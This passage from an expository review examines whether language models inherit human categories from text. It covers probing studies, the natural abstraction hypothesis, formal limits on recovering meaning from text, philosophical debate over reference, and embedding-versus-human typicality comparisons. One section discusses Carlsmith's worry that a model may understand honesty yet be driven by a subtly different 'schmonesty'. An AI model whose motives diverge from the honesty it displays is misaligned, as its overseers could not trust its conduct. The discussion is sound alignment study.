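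A linear formula fitted to the small model's internal numbers identified the active feature 57.7% of the time. Random guessing among the eight features would be right 12.5% of the time, and an ideal observer who knew exactly how the text was made would be right 76.2% of the time. Each token gave only slight evidence about the feature, so a model can pick up a hidden influence on writing even when that influence isn't obvious. This also supports the second premise, since most categories matter to only a few of the words in a passage.

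The small model had also learned something about how the features were related. Jerpelea averaged its internal numbers for each feature and tested whether the eight averages formed a circle. Of the 2,520 possible orders around a ring, the true one fitted best, though the ring explained only 38% of the variation among the averages. In a model trained on text where the features switched at random, the true order fitted no better than most others. A model can therefore learn from text how the values of a hidden variable are related, as well as which one is active.

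A model can also predict well without finding the structure that a scientist would use. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it could predict the paths of planets in solar systems it had never seen. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational forces on the planets, which should have been easy if it had learned Newton's laws. But the forces it predicted followed a nonsensical law, which changed depending on which sample of solar systems the researchers used.

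This result is weaker evidence against the third premise than it first appears. Kepler could predict orbits very accurately from their shapes without knowing about gravitational force, so a network that only has to predict orbits may not need to learn about it either. The premise is only that a model learns what helps with its training task. Human writing covers far more than one task, and the category of vegetables helps to predict recipes, diets, seed catalogues and school menus. A model could learn a separate trick for each, but a shared category would be more efficient. This is a reason to expect that a model would learn one, but it isn't proof.

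The experiments also measured different things. Shai and colleagues looked for information inside a network, while Vafa and colleagues looked at what a network relies on when it learns a new task from a few examples. In the board game Othello, their networks tended to treat positions according to the legal next moves rather than the full arrangement of the board. A network could contain the full arrangement and still not rely on it for a new task.

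The third premise is therefore too strong. A good predictor has to distinguish, at least approximately, situations that lead to different text, but it doesn't have to do so the way people do. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, note an old philosophical point, associated with W. V. Quine, that two models can make exactly the same predictions with radically different internal structures. The experiments support the weaker premise that networks often represent hidden influences on their training data when doing so helps, and sometimes in a form that researchers can easily read.

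### Knowing a category and using it

Even if the weaker premise is true, a model may represent a category only as a fact about writers. Astrologers describe Scorpios as secretive and Geminis as talkative, so a model has to keep track of star signs to predict horoscopes. Training penalizes the model equally whether it treats Scorpios as secretive or as people whom astrologers call secretive. It would be alarming if a model that could write a good horoscope also used star signs to choose between job applicants.

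In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues that training on human text gives models concepts such as honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness very early, and that later training can then use them. Natural selection, by contrast, could not make people care directly about their inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, how well they and their relatives pass on shared genes), because people had no concept of it until recently.

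Carlsmith claims only that a model's early understanding of human concepts makes those concepts more likely to shape its motives. The essay acknowledges that a model could know what honesty means without being honest, and repeats a common phrase for this problem, "the genie knows but doesn't care". Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when the essay appeared, still thinks it plausible that the model's motives will be strange.

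To show how a model could end up with nearly the right concept, the essay compares two AI systems that behave honestly throughout training. One is motivated by honesty and the other by "schmonesty", which agrees with honesty in every case that came up in training but differs in some others. Having read about honesty doesn't guarantee that a model will learn honesty rather than schmonesty in later training. Carlsmith replies that the difference may not matter much, because two honest people can disagree about far-fetched cases and still both be trustworthy in practice.

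A model may also have its own categories alongside the human ones. *Asking without Telling* (2020) looked for them in two early text-trained networks, BERT and ELMo. The method trains a simple classifier on a yes-or-no question about language, but makes it sort the examples into unnamed groups first. Some of the groups matched familiar categories, such as names that refer to people. Others, such as separate groups for large and small numbers, were not among the categories that linguists had marked in the data.

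That division is hardly alien, since people also distinguish large numbers from small ones. An inhuman category would be harder to notice, because researchers would have no name for it and might dismiss it as noise. Carlsmith similarly says that studies that find human concepts inside models have serious selection effects. Such studies can show that human categories are present, but not how much else the models contain.

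### The rival explanation

The natural abstraction hypothesis also predicts that models will learn human categories, but for a different reason. According to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, most physical systems affect distant things in ways that depend on only a small part of their detail. For example, a gear contains a vast number of moving atoms, but predicting what the gearbox will do requires only the gear's angle of rotation. Wentworth claims that people's everyday concepts capture this relevant detail, and that many different kinds of learner will converge on them.

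Wentworth and Lorell have since worked out when two learners are bound to share a concept. In their setup, Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them by different hidden variables. They call one of Alice's variables a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once Alice knows the variable, one part tells her nothing more about the other.
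- *Redundancy*: she can work out the variable from either part alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions for two well-separated regions of the gas. Alice can work out the temperature from either region, and once she knows it, she can learn nothing about the motions of the molecules in one region from those in the other. A species may also come close to meeting the conditions. Alice can learn what a tiger is from either of two unrelated tigers, and once she knows that, she can learn little more about one by examining the other.

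Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's variable is a natural latent, then Bob's variables determine it, as long as Bob's also satisfy mediation. Mediation means that Bob's variables capture everything the two parts have in common, and redundancy makes Alice's variable one of those things. They also prove that no other kind of variable has this guarantee, and that both results hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately. The theorem doesn't show that natural latents are common, or that "tree" and "justice" are among them.

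One argument that concepts converge is that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear it. This fits the finding that infants can tell dogs from cats at a few months old. But babies also share human senses and needs, so they might converge with adults for reasons that wouldn't apply to a machine. Names can also lead infants to redraw category boundaries they had formed by sight, which the convergence hypothesis doesn't obviously predict.

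The strongest objections are based on how differently languages and cultures divide the world, even though human brains are much alike. Wentworth answers that natural abstractions form a roughly discrete set, from which people choose according to their needs and surroundings. Islanders near the equator may have no concept of snow, but they won't have a slightly different concept in its place. If the same held for honesty, there would be few close variants ("schmonesty") for training to confuse with it. One commenter doubts that this applies to concepts such as justice, which probably depend on human instincts and their long evolutionary history.

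Legal concepts are another difficult case. American law gave landowners control of the air above their land to an indefinite height until lawmakers changed this after the invention of the aeroplane. A commenter saw this as a concept changing to suit a new purpose. Wentworth replied that people are bad at defining their natural concepts and had merely corrected a poor definition. He could say the same about the rule of thumb that separates trees from shrubs. The reply is reasonable for trees, but if it can explain away every change in a category, it is hard to say what would count against the hypothesis.

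The two explanations make different predictions for some categories and learners, as the table shows.

| Case | Inheritance from language | Natural abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Categories that follow the world's structure, such as "tiger" | A text-trained model has them because writers do | Any capable learner with suitable data has them |
| Conventional categories, such as "weed" and "misdemeanour" | The model has them, with the same boundaries as its writers | Learners that observe only the physical world don't converge on them |
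| Learners given no language | Their categories may differ from human ones, most of all the conventional ones | They still find the categories that follow the world's structure |

Conventional categories, such as the line between dolphins and whales, are better evidence than others that a model inherited its categories from people. A weed is a plant growing where somebody doesn't want it, so the same dandelion can be a weed in a lawn and a salad crop next door. A misdemeanour is a crime that the law classes as less serious than a felony, and the line between them varies from place to place. If a model follows these boundaries, including the local differences, it almost certainly got them from people. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives the example of the pawn in chess, a concept nobody would form by studying a small piece of carved wood without already knowing the game.

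Learning from people doesn't always require language, though. One commenter suggested that an unnatural concept can become natural if influential agents use it, because it then helps to predict what happens elsewhere, and Wentworth agreed. A learner that watched courts without understanding any language might notice that some offences lead to short prison terms and others to long ones. It would then have discovered something like the category of misdemeanour, but only because people had already organised their courts around that category.

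Exact number is hard to classify as simply natural or conventional. It seems to follow the world's structure, since a pile of seven stones contains seven whether or not anybody counts them, yet people without number words have difficulty with it. Wentworth can reply that not every mind uses every natural abstraction. But if most people need language to learn even this one, a category can be both natural and inherited, and the two explanations will often both be true.

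Learners without language should therefore provide the clearest test. Lupyan and colleagues predict that AI systems trained without language could match the kinds of intelligence animals have, but would struggle with analogies and with understanding other minds. The test is only fair if the other training data are also free of human categories. Photographs contain no words, but they can still reflect human categories because people chose what to photograph and usually put it in the middle of the frame.

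## What text alone cannot settle: formal limits and the dispute over reference

Even a perfect predictor of human writing can learn only what the writing reveals. Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that text alone doesn't reveal meaning, an influential challenge to claims that models understand language. Computer scientists have since tried to prove how much a learner can recover from text, while philosophers have argued about whether a model's words refer to anything.

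### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at finding patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

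The octopus copes well with small talk. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus knows "coconut" and "rope" only as words, so it repeats what B often said in reply to similar messages, "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be satisfied, because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A. She asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, and the octopus can't help.

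Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to convey with it. These intentions usually concern something outside language, such as a window that somebody wants opened. The cable carries only the expressions, so they argue that the octopus can't learn the relation, however long it listens.

The bear story has not held up as a prediction. When Bender and Koller gave A's question to GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice. They have had post-training, and many have learned from images, but their training text is also far more informative than the octopus's. It includes millions of explanations written for strangers, whereas two islanders who can both see a coconut have no reason to describe it.

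The story is stronger as an argument about what words stand for. If somebody showed the octopus a coconut and a mango, it would not know which was the "coconut". It might still have noticed that "coconut" and "mango" appear in similar messages, and so have learned part of a category without being able to recognise any of its members. Bender and Koller accept that models learn such similarities from text, but consider them only a weak reflection of meaning.

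### How much of the meaning is in the words

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, turn the octopus's problem into one of measurement. They describe an act of communication with three variables:

- *M*, the meaning the speaker intends, such as a particular person or colour.
- *C*, the context that speaker and listener share, including where they are, who they are and what they have already said.
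- *U*, the utterance, which is the words the speaker produces.

They measure uncertainty in bits. Choosing between two equally likely possibilities involves one bit of uncertainty, and choosing among four involves two. H(*M* | *U*) is the average uncertainty about the meaning for somebody who knows only the words. It has two parts:

H(*M* | *U*) = H(*M* | *U*, *C*) + I(*M*; *C* | *U*)

Somebody who has only the words faces two kinds of uncertainty about what the speaker meant. The first is the uncertainty that remains even for a listener who knows both the words and the context, which Cheng and Cotterell assume is small because people usually understand each other. The second is the uncertainty that the context removes for a listener who already knows the words.

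Suppose a café sells coffee in four sizes, 8, 12, 16 and 20 ounces, and customers order them equally often. The upstairs counter sells only the 8 and 16, and the downstairs counter only the 12 and 20. At both counters, customers ask for a "small" or a "large". The staff always know which cup to fetch, so H(*M* | *U*, *C*) is zero. But somebody who reads only the word "small" can't tell whether the customer wanted 8 or 12 ounces, which leaves one bit of uncertainty that only the context can resolve.

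A language model computes its internal numbers from the words, so they can't contain more information about this customer's order than the words do. Training on a million more orders wouldn't change that. Cheng and Cotterell use this fact to set a ceiling on *p*, the probability that any system recovers the right meaning from any representation of the utterance. If there are |*M*| possible meanings, then:

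*p* ≤ 1 − (H(*M* | *U*) − H₂(*p*)) / log₂(|*M*| − 1)

H₂(*p*) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right, and equals −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). Because *p* appears on both sides of the formula, the ceiling is the largest value of *p* that satisfies it. For the café, with one unresolved bit and four sizes, the ceiling is about 0.81.

Yet a reader who sees only "small" has to guess between two cups, and will be right half the time at best. The formula allows 0.81 because it accounts for the amount of uncertainty but not its distribution. The uncertainty would also be one bit if one size had a probability of 0.81 and the other three shared the rest equally, and then the best guess would be right 81% of the time. The formula has to hold in both cases, so it gives an upper limit on a system's accuracy rather than an estimate of it.

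Cheng and Cotterell tested the limit on Mandarin, whose speakers often drop a pronoun that the listener can work out. They used about 905,000 lines of television subtitles, each with one intended pronoun, which the speaker had dropped in 20% of the lines. They ran a sample of the lines through six open models, three of which had also learned from images. They then trained small classifiers to predict, from each model's internal numbers, which of 12 pronouns the speaker intended.

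A simple rule that copies the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guesses "I" was right 85% of the time. None of the models did much better, and all stayed below the ceiling, which Cheng and Cotterell give as 0.93 in one place and 0.94 in another. They seem to have calculated this ceiling by sorting the lines into 13 forms, one for each pronoun and one for a dropped pronoun. The other words in a line can give clues too, so the true ceiling may be higher. The models also read each line by itself, though the previous line would often have shown whom the speaker was talking about.

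The second test used a game in which two people saw the same three colour chips, and one described a chip for the other to pick. Cheng and Cotterell kept the 38,975 rounds in which the listener picked correctly. The models received only the description, such as "darkish red", and a small network predicted the exact colour from the models' internal numbers. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 0.2 of the true colour, in a space with three dimensions that each run from 0 to 1. The ceiling on accuracy was 0.70, and all six models scored below it.

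This second ceiling is less secure. To apply their method to a continuous range of colours, Cheng and Cotterell choose reference colours at least 0.4 apart and replace each colour with the nearest one. Their proof wrongly assumes that a prediction within 0.2 of the true colour always has the same nearest reference colour. Suppose one dimension has reference points at 0 and 0.4, the true value is 0.19 and the prediction is 0.21. The prediction is off by only 0.02, but its nearest reference point is 0.4, while the true value's is 0. A limit on finding the right reference colour is therefore not always a limit on predicting the colour itself. The ceiling for a fixed set of meanings, such as pronouns, doesn't have this problem.

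### From one utterance to a category

The theorem concerns what a speaker meant on one occasion, but a learner can build up a category from many occasions. A model that had read the café's staff manual would know exactly which cup "small" covers at each counter, so it would have inherited the café's categories, including their odd boundaries. If it were given a single order without being told the counter, it would still be right only half the time, and so would the café's staff. Failing to recover what one speaker meant therefore doesn't show that a learner lacks the category.

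Surrounding text can also supply some of the context. Cheng and Cotterell count earlier conversation as part of *C*, but a model usually reads a whole passage at once. If the passage begins "I went upstairs for a coffee", the order is no longer uncertain. Cheng and Cotterell leave limits for learners with richer context to future work.

The limit matters more when writers consistently leave the same thing out. People seldom mention that an elephant is gray, for example, and if nobody ever did, more text of the same kind wouldn't help a learner. This is most likely to affect categories that depend on how things look or feel. The size of the effect depends on what people write, which the theorem can't predict.

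Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, had reached a parallel result from the theory of computation. Their learner can check whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. These checks are an idealised version of hints in text, such as programmers' assertions that *x* equals 3. If every expression has the same value wherever it appears, the learner can work out which expressions are equivalent. It goes through all possible expressions in a fixed order and represents "2+2" by the first one with the same value, so every expression equal to four gets the same representation.

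If values depend on context, the task can become impossible. The proof uses short programs that check whether a number is less than a secret number, which may be infinite. Suppose the learner tries several numbers up to 1,000 and the answer is always yes. The secret number could be 1,001 or infinite, so the learner can't be sure of the answer for larger numbers. The same uncertainty remains if the learner tries larger numbers and the answer is still yes.

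This result assumes the learner must be right in infinitely many cases. If only numbers up to a million matter, the learner can find out all it needs with about 20 questions, by halving the range each time. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect a similar result to hold. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) reports that models trained only on expressions from an artificial logical language learned to evaluate them when context did not affect their meaning, but did much worse when it did.

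### Elms, beeches and arthritis

These formal results concern what a learner can work out. A separate question is what makes a word *refer*, or stand for one thing rather than another. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge rejected the view that a word refers to whatever fits the speaker's idea of it, arguing that people successfully use words for things they can't identify.

Many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech. If such a speaker points to an elm and says "this is a beech", the statement is false, so "beech" must refer to beeches even when this speaker uses it. Putnam (1973) explains this by a division of linguistic labour, in which some members of a community can recognise elms and everybody else relies on those members. A person can therefore learn the meaning of "elm" without learning to recognise one.

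Burge made a similar argument about thoughts. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Foundations of Mind* recounts his example of a man who asks his doctor whether he has arthritis in his thigh. The doctor says that arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints, so the man gives up the idea and asks what else might be wrong. He accepts that he was wrong about arthritis, much as a child does on learning that whales aren't fish, and doesn't insist that he was using the word in his own way.

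Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and personal history, in a community that uses "arthritis" for a wider range of complaints, including his. MIT's *Burge, Individualism and the Mental* quotes the conclusion that in this community the man would lack some, and probably all, of the thoughts about arthritis that he has in the first case. The two cases differ only in how other people use the word. According to *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought*, Burge's arguments have convinced most philosophers that someone can have a thought involving a concept without fully grasping the concept.

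Such views are called *externalism* because they make meaning depend partly on things outside the speaker. They suggest a reply to Bender and Koller. If people can refer to things they have never met and can't recognise, perhaps a model can too.

### Do models' words refer?

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, develop this reply with two cases. In the first, ants crawling through sand happen to trace "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the second, a student called Luke, who has read that sentence and knows nothing else about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, sends it to a friend. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the theorem. Yet Luke's only substantial belief about "Peano" fits Gödel.

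According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. The words in a model's training text have the same kind of history. The octopus argument leaves this history out. In it, the messages count only as patterns, although people have long used those patterns to refer to things. Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns to communicate only through text on a screen. They suggest that most people would say Izzy can refer to Peano.

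They don't claim to have shown that a model is more like Luke than like the ants. Which one it resembles more depends on whether it belongs to a speech community, and belonging may require an intention to use words as others do. They argue that this intention can be simple, because small children refer to things without ever thinking about speech communities. Whether a model can have even this simple intention is an open question.

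Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, treats the intention to preserve a word's reference as decisive. Saul Kripke, who proposed the idea of a chain of use, held that each new user of a name must intend to refer to the same thing as the person they learned it from. Ostertag argues that a word's history alone doesn't determine what it refers to. English speakers' use of "water" goes back to encounters with H₂O, but every one of those encounters also involved oxygen, so something else must explain why "water" doesn't refer to oxygen. Deferring to chemists doesn't easily solve the problem, because chemists themselves use "water" more or less strictly depending on the experiment.

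Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of LLMs are Meaningless*, arguing that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, that models can't plausibly have these intentions, and that deference is no substitute.

In their 2026 reply, *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy object that Mandelkern and Linzen's examples are all names and words for natural kinds, such as "water". It is much less clear what the history of "democracy" or "love" would lead back to. Words such as "here" and "us" depend on who is speaking and where, and a model has no obvious location. Baggio and Murphy also reject the externalist picture for humans. In their view, people refer by using words, and the way human minds organise the world makes this possible.

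But they still want to say that a model's statements can be true or false, since people need to check them. They propose that a model's summary of physics papers can be *about* electrons even if the model can't refer to electrons. This seems a reasonable compromise for anyone who wants to check a summary, though it doesn't explain what makes a text about one thing rather than another.

Other philosophers look for a connection to the world in how a model was trained. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that reference depends on whether training selected internal states because they carry information that guides successful behaviour. On this account, adding a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, and learning to predict text may sometimes be enough.

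Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, criticises the narrower view that a model's words refer only after people have trained it with feedback. Suppose a model is already so good that the feedback changes none of its weights. The model would be identical before and after, yet on this view its words would refer only afterwards. Søgaard finds this absurd. An externalist might accept it, because Burge's two patients are also identical and still have different thoughts.

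### What deference would give a model

If deference works for models, then the *extension* of a model's word "elm", the set of things the word applies to, is all elms and nothing else, however little information about elms the training text contained. The extension could be correct even where the text is wrong. If botanists discovered that they had mistaken some other species for elms, then on Putnam's view the word would never have applied to those trees, even if the training text called them elms.

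Deference gives a less definite result when a community doesn't agree on how to use a word. Cooks and botanists apply "fruit" to different things, and a model has learned from the writing of both. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, which could leave the reference of some of its words indeterminate. They add that the same is true of people, to a lesser degree.

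Even if a model's word has a definite extension, the model may still be unable to sort cases. A person who can't tell elms from beeches still refers to exactly the elms when using the word "elm". Nor does anyone learn through deference which elms are typical or which diseases elms are likely to share. Luke acquired the use of a name from a single false sentence, so a model that inherits categories only in this sense has inherited very little.

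The ability to sort doesn't depend on reference either. A model that has read tree guides may have learned that elm leaves are usually lopsided at the base and that beech bark is smooth and gray. Given a written description of a tree, it could name the species more reliably than many people who have seen elms all their lives. This would be equally true if Baggio and Murphy are right that its words don't refer to anything. But a model that takes only text couldn't identify a tree until somebody described its leaves and bark.

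## Comparing the categories inside models with human judgments

A model that correctly names an elm from a written description may still differ from people over which trees are typical or what else an elm resembles. Psychologists have collected human judgments on such questions since the 1970s. Researchers compare models with these judgments either by measuring distances between the models' embeddings or by asking the models the same questions psychologists asked people. The two methods often give different results.

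### Sorting items by their embeddings

The psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked people how good an example of its category each item on a list was. They rated an orange, for instance, as a more typical fruit than a squash. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, digitised the ratings from two of Rosch's studies and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg, which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. They compared the ratings with embeddings from more than 40 models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They couldn't include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, whose embeddings are not public.

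The researchers took embeddings from two places in each model. The first was the *static* embedding, the set of numbers a model starts with for each word or fragment, which is the same in every sentence. The second was the model's layers, which adjust those numbers to suit the surrounding words. In this test, each item followed the words "This is a". A standard program called k-means then sorted the embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories, without using people's groupings. It picks provisional centres, assigns each item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats until the clusters settle.

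To score the match, Shani and colleagues used *adjusted mutual information*, or AMI. Mutual information (MI) is the number of bits by which learning an item's cluster reduces uncertainty about its human category. Random clusters would also overlap a little with human categories, so the measure subtracts the overlap expected by chance:

AMI = (MI − expected MI) / (H − expected MI)

H is the average uncertainty in the two groupings. A perfect match scores 1, and random clusters score about 0. Suppose a list contains four birds and four pieces of furniture, and a model's two clusters are correct except that a penguin and a stool are swapped. Six of the eight items are in the right cluster, but the clusters provide only 0.19 bits of a possible 1. Random clusters would provide 0.11 on average, so the AMI is just 0.08. The same share of mistakes lowers the score less on longer lists, but a model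 can still sort many items correctly and score well below 1.

Shani and colleagues report an average AMI of about 0.45 for static embeddings and 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large, an older model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides, scored 0.60 with 340 million parameters and matched or beat models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, early programs that give each word one fixed embedding, came close to the best layers of modern models. Simple patterns of word co-occurrence therefore seem to be enough to recover much of the human sorting.

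The exact scores are less certain. Choosing each model's best layer by its AMI somewhat inflates the peak figures. The paper's appendix also gives much lower static scores for each of the three sets of ratings, between 0.16 and 0.27 for BERT-large and below 0.15 for most other models. The same table has negative values for normalised mutual information, which can't be negative, so at least some of its columns must be wrong.

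The researchers also tracked one model, OLMo-7B, across 57 checkpoints saved during training. Its AMI rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps, and only slowly after that. Meanwhile, the best match to human categories shifted from the 29th layer to the 23rd. A model apparently learns the broad categories early, but the way it represents them keeps changing for much of training.

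### Typicality is harder to find

A model can agree with people about which things are birds without agreeing that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues tested for typicality by measuring how close each item's embedding is to the embedding of its category's name, such as "robin" to "bird". They then compared how these distances and people's typicality ratings ranked the items. The table gives the correlations, all for static embeddings.

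| Model | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (text half of a picture-and-caption model) | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Most models scored below 0.2, and the large modern ones did worse than Word2Vec. But the comparison used static embeddings, which are all that Word2Vec produces but only the starting point for Llama's computation. Llama also splits the average item into about two fragments, whose embeddings the researchers averaged, although they found that the number of fragments didn't explain their results.

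The correlations with typicality were generally weaker still in the later layers, which sorted items best, and BERT-large's fell to between −0.12 and 0.15. This may be because the later layers of a model such as Llama prepare it to predict the next word, and what follows "This is a robin" depends on much besides how typical a bird the robin is. The paper is also unclear about what it measured, since its table captions describe the distance from an item to the centre of a cluster, not to the category's name.

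### Are human categories inefficient?

Shani and colleagues draw a larger conclusion, that models compress information aggressively while people keep less efficient categories that preserve more meaning. They base it on a score that adds the cost of a grouping to the spread inside its groups, with lower totals counting as more efficient:

L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance from each item to the centre of its group)

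I(X; C) is the number of bits that an item's group *C* provides about which item *X* it is, and β, set to 1, is the weight given to spread. Many small groups require more bits but have little spread. The models' clusters always scored lower than the human categories.

The comparison favours the models, because k-means forms its clusters by reducing their spread in a model's embeddings, and the researchers measured the spread of the human categories in the same embeddings. Suppose a model places five animals along a line, with the robin at 1, the sparrow at 2, the penguin at 8, the seal at 9 and the walrus at 10. K-means groups the penguin with the seal and the walrus, while people group it with the other birds. Both groupings have one group of two and one of three, so both need 0.97 bits. The average squared distance to the group's mean is 0.5 for k-means and 5.83 for people, which gives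 totals of 1.47 and 6.80.

The human grouping scores worse only because this model put the penguin near the seal. If the distances came from people's judgments of similarity, the human grouping might score better. The number of bits also partly reflects the psychologists' choices, because it depends on the sizes of the groups, and they decided how many birds or fruits to put on their lists.

A fair test would need distances that don't come from either side. The score also had no reliable relationship with ability, as measured by a standard knowledge test in 13 models. *Evolution and Compression in LLMs* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2026), by contrast, treats human categories as efficient, and finds that human-like categories can emerge in language models through the same principle. Other models in the study settled on systems that were too simple.

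### Asking the model instead

Comparing a model's embeddings of two words can give a different result from asking the model about them. "Small" and "big" appear in nearly the same sentences, so their embeddings can lie close together, even though a chatbot wouldn't say that they mean the same thing. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, tested whether models place a word nearer to its synonym than to its opposite, using 349 sets of words such as "small", "little" and "big". BERT, the best of the models, did so 72% of the time, and GPT-2 did so 50% of the time, which is chance level.

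*A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compared both methods on judging how closely pairs of objects are related. Ratings by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI chat model, correlated with people's at 0.74. Distances between GloVe embeddings reached 0.64, and those between newer Ada embeddings only 0.44. The models that agreed best with people did so mainly on pairs within a category, such as cow and goat. They rated most pairs from different categories, such as cow and phone, as almost completely unrelated.

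Models' judgments of typicality also match people's better when the models are asked directly than their embeddings suggest. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) tested models in Italian on narrow categories, such as kinds of drinking glass. The models produced different examples from those that came most readily to people, but they could often tell which of two items was more typical, for example that a tumbler is a more typical glass than a shot glass. They did best on pairs where people had mentioned one item much more often than the other.

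When asked for an example of a category, models tend to give its most typical members even more often than people do. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared one-word answers from 105 models with the first answers that American students gave around 2004. Oak made up 95% of the models' answers for trees and 31% of the students'. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of students but made up only 3 of the models' 828 answers. The models still kept to the human categories, since 92% of their answers matched one given by at least one student.

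Models show a similar lack of variety in free word association. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) gave three models the same cue words as people. On a measure of how varied the responses were, people averaged 38.4, while Mistral, Llama and Qwen averaged 14.5, 6.8 and 1.4. Raising the temperature, which makes a model choose less likely words more often, brought Mistral up to 33.8 and Llama to 27.5, but made their associations less typical of people's. Some of the difference is expected, because asking one model repeatedly is more like asking one person repeatedly than asking a hundred different people.

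### Human-like structure from text prediction alone

Comparisons between models and people depend on what researchers measure inside the model. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for directions in a model's internal numbers that separate categories such as possible and impossible events. These directions distinguished possible, impossible and nonsensical sentences more reliably than earlier studies had suggested models could. They also tracked finer differences in how people classified the sentences. A well-chosen direction isolates the distinction being studied from everything else the model represents about a sentence, all of which affects a raw distance.

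In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Ningyu Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used descriptions instead of single words. They showed each model a few descriptions paired with the words they define, then had it supply the word for a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite". They recorded the model's internal numbers just before it answered. Descriptions avoid the ambiguity of words like "bat", and the model has to combine the words of a description before the researchers measure anything.

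The main tests used Llama 3 70B in its base form, which has had no post-training, and objects from THINGS, a database of 1,854 objects with pictures. With 24 examples to follow, the model supplied the right word for a description 89% of the time. The researchers also tried to mislead the model with an example that paired the description being tested with a random string of letters. When that was the only example, the model copied the string. As they added correct examples for other objects, it increasingly gave the real word instead.

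The recorded numbers matched human judgments well. Ningyu Xu and colleagues sorted the objects by comparing each one with a prototype of every category. This method chose the right category 91% of the time with the recorded numbers and 78% of the time with FastText, another program that gives each word a fixed embedding. The recorded numbers also predicted where people would place things on particular scales, such as how fast an animal is compared with other animals. Over 52 combinations of category and scale, the median correlation with people's ratings was 0.82, and the lowest was for clothing rated by age.

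The model's numbers did less well on a task in which people see pictures of three objects and pick the odd one out. They predicted people's choices 52% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, and disagreement among people limits any predictor to about 68%. Errors were most common when people had relied on colour or texture. The researchers compare this with blind people's uncertainty about the colours of animals.

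These results conflict with those of Shani and colleagues less than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Ningyu Xu's team supplied the human categories and asked which one each object was nearest to, whereas Shani and colleagues used k-means to group the objects without those categories. An embedding that contains the human categories along with many other groupings would easily pass the first test but could do badly on the second. The tasks also gave the models different amounts of information, since a description such as "a small bird with a red breast" contains much more than "robin".

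Ningyu Xu's team also tested 66 other open models. The more closely a model's arrangement of objects matched Llama 3 70B's, the better it did on tests of language understanding and reasoning, with a correlation of 0.83. The team connects this result with the idea that AI models converge on one representation of reality, which is close to the natural abstraction hypothesis. But all these models learned from human writing, much of it probably the same, so we would expect the same convergence if they inherited their categories from that writing.

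### What brings models closer to people

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, examined which features of a model's design and training are associated with human-like judgments. They gave each of 77 open models 35,000 questions about a set of 128 objects. Each question asked which of two objects was most similar to a third. They used the answers to build a map for each model, placing objects the model judged similar close together. They then rotated, shifted and scaled each map to fit one based on 4.7 million human choices, and measured how much of the variation in the human map it matched.

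Instruction tuning, post-training on examples of requests and good responses, was the strongest predictor of a match with human judgments, even after adjusting for model size and other features. Models with longer internal lists of numbers and those that could take in longer texts also matched better. Training on images did not improve the match. Repeating the analysis with 213 emotion words gave similar results. In the few model families with published versions from successive stages of post-training, the match improved after training on examples and on people's preferences, but changed less after training on automatically scored tasks.

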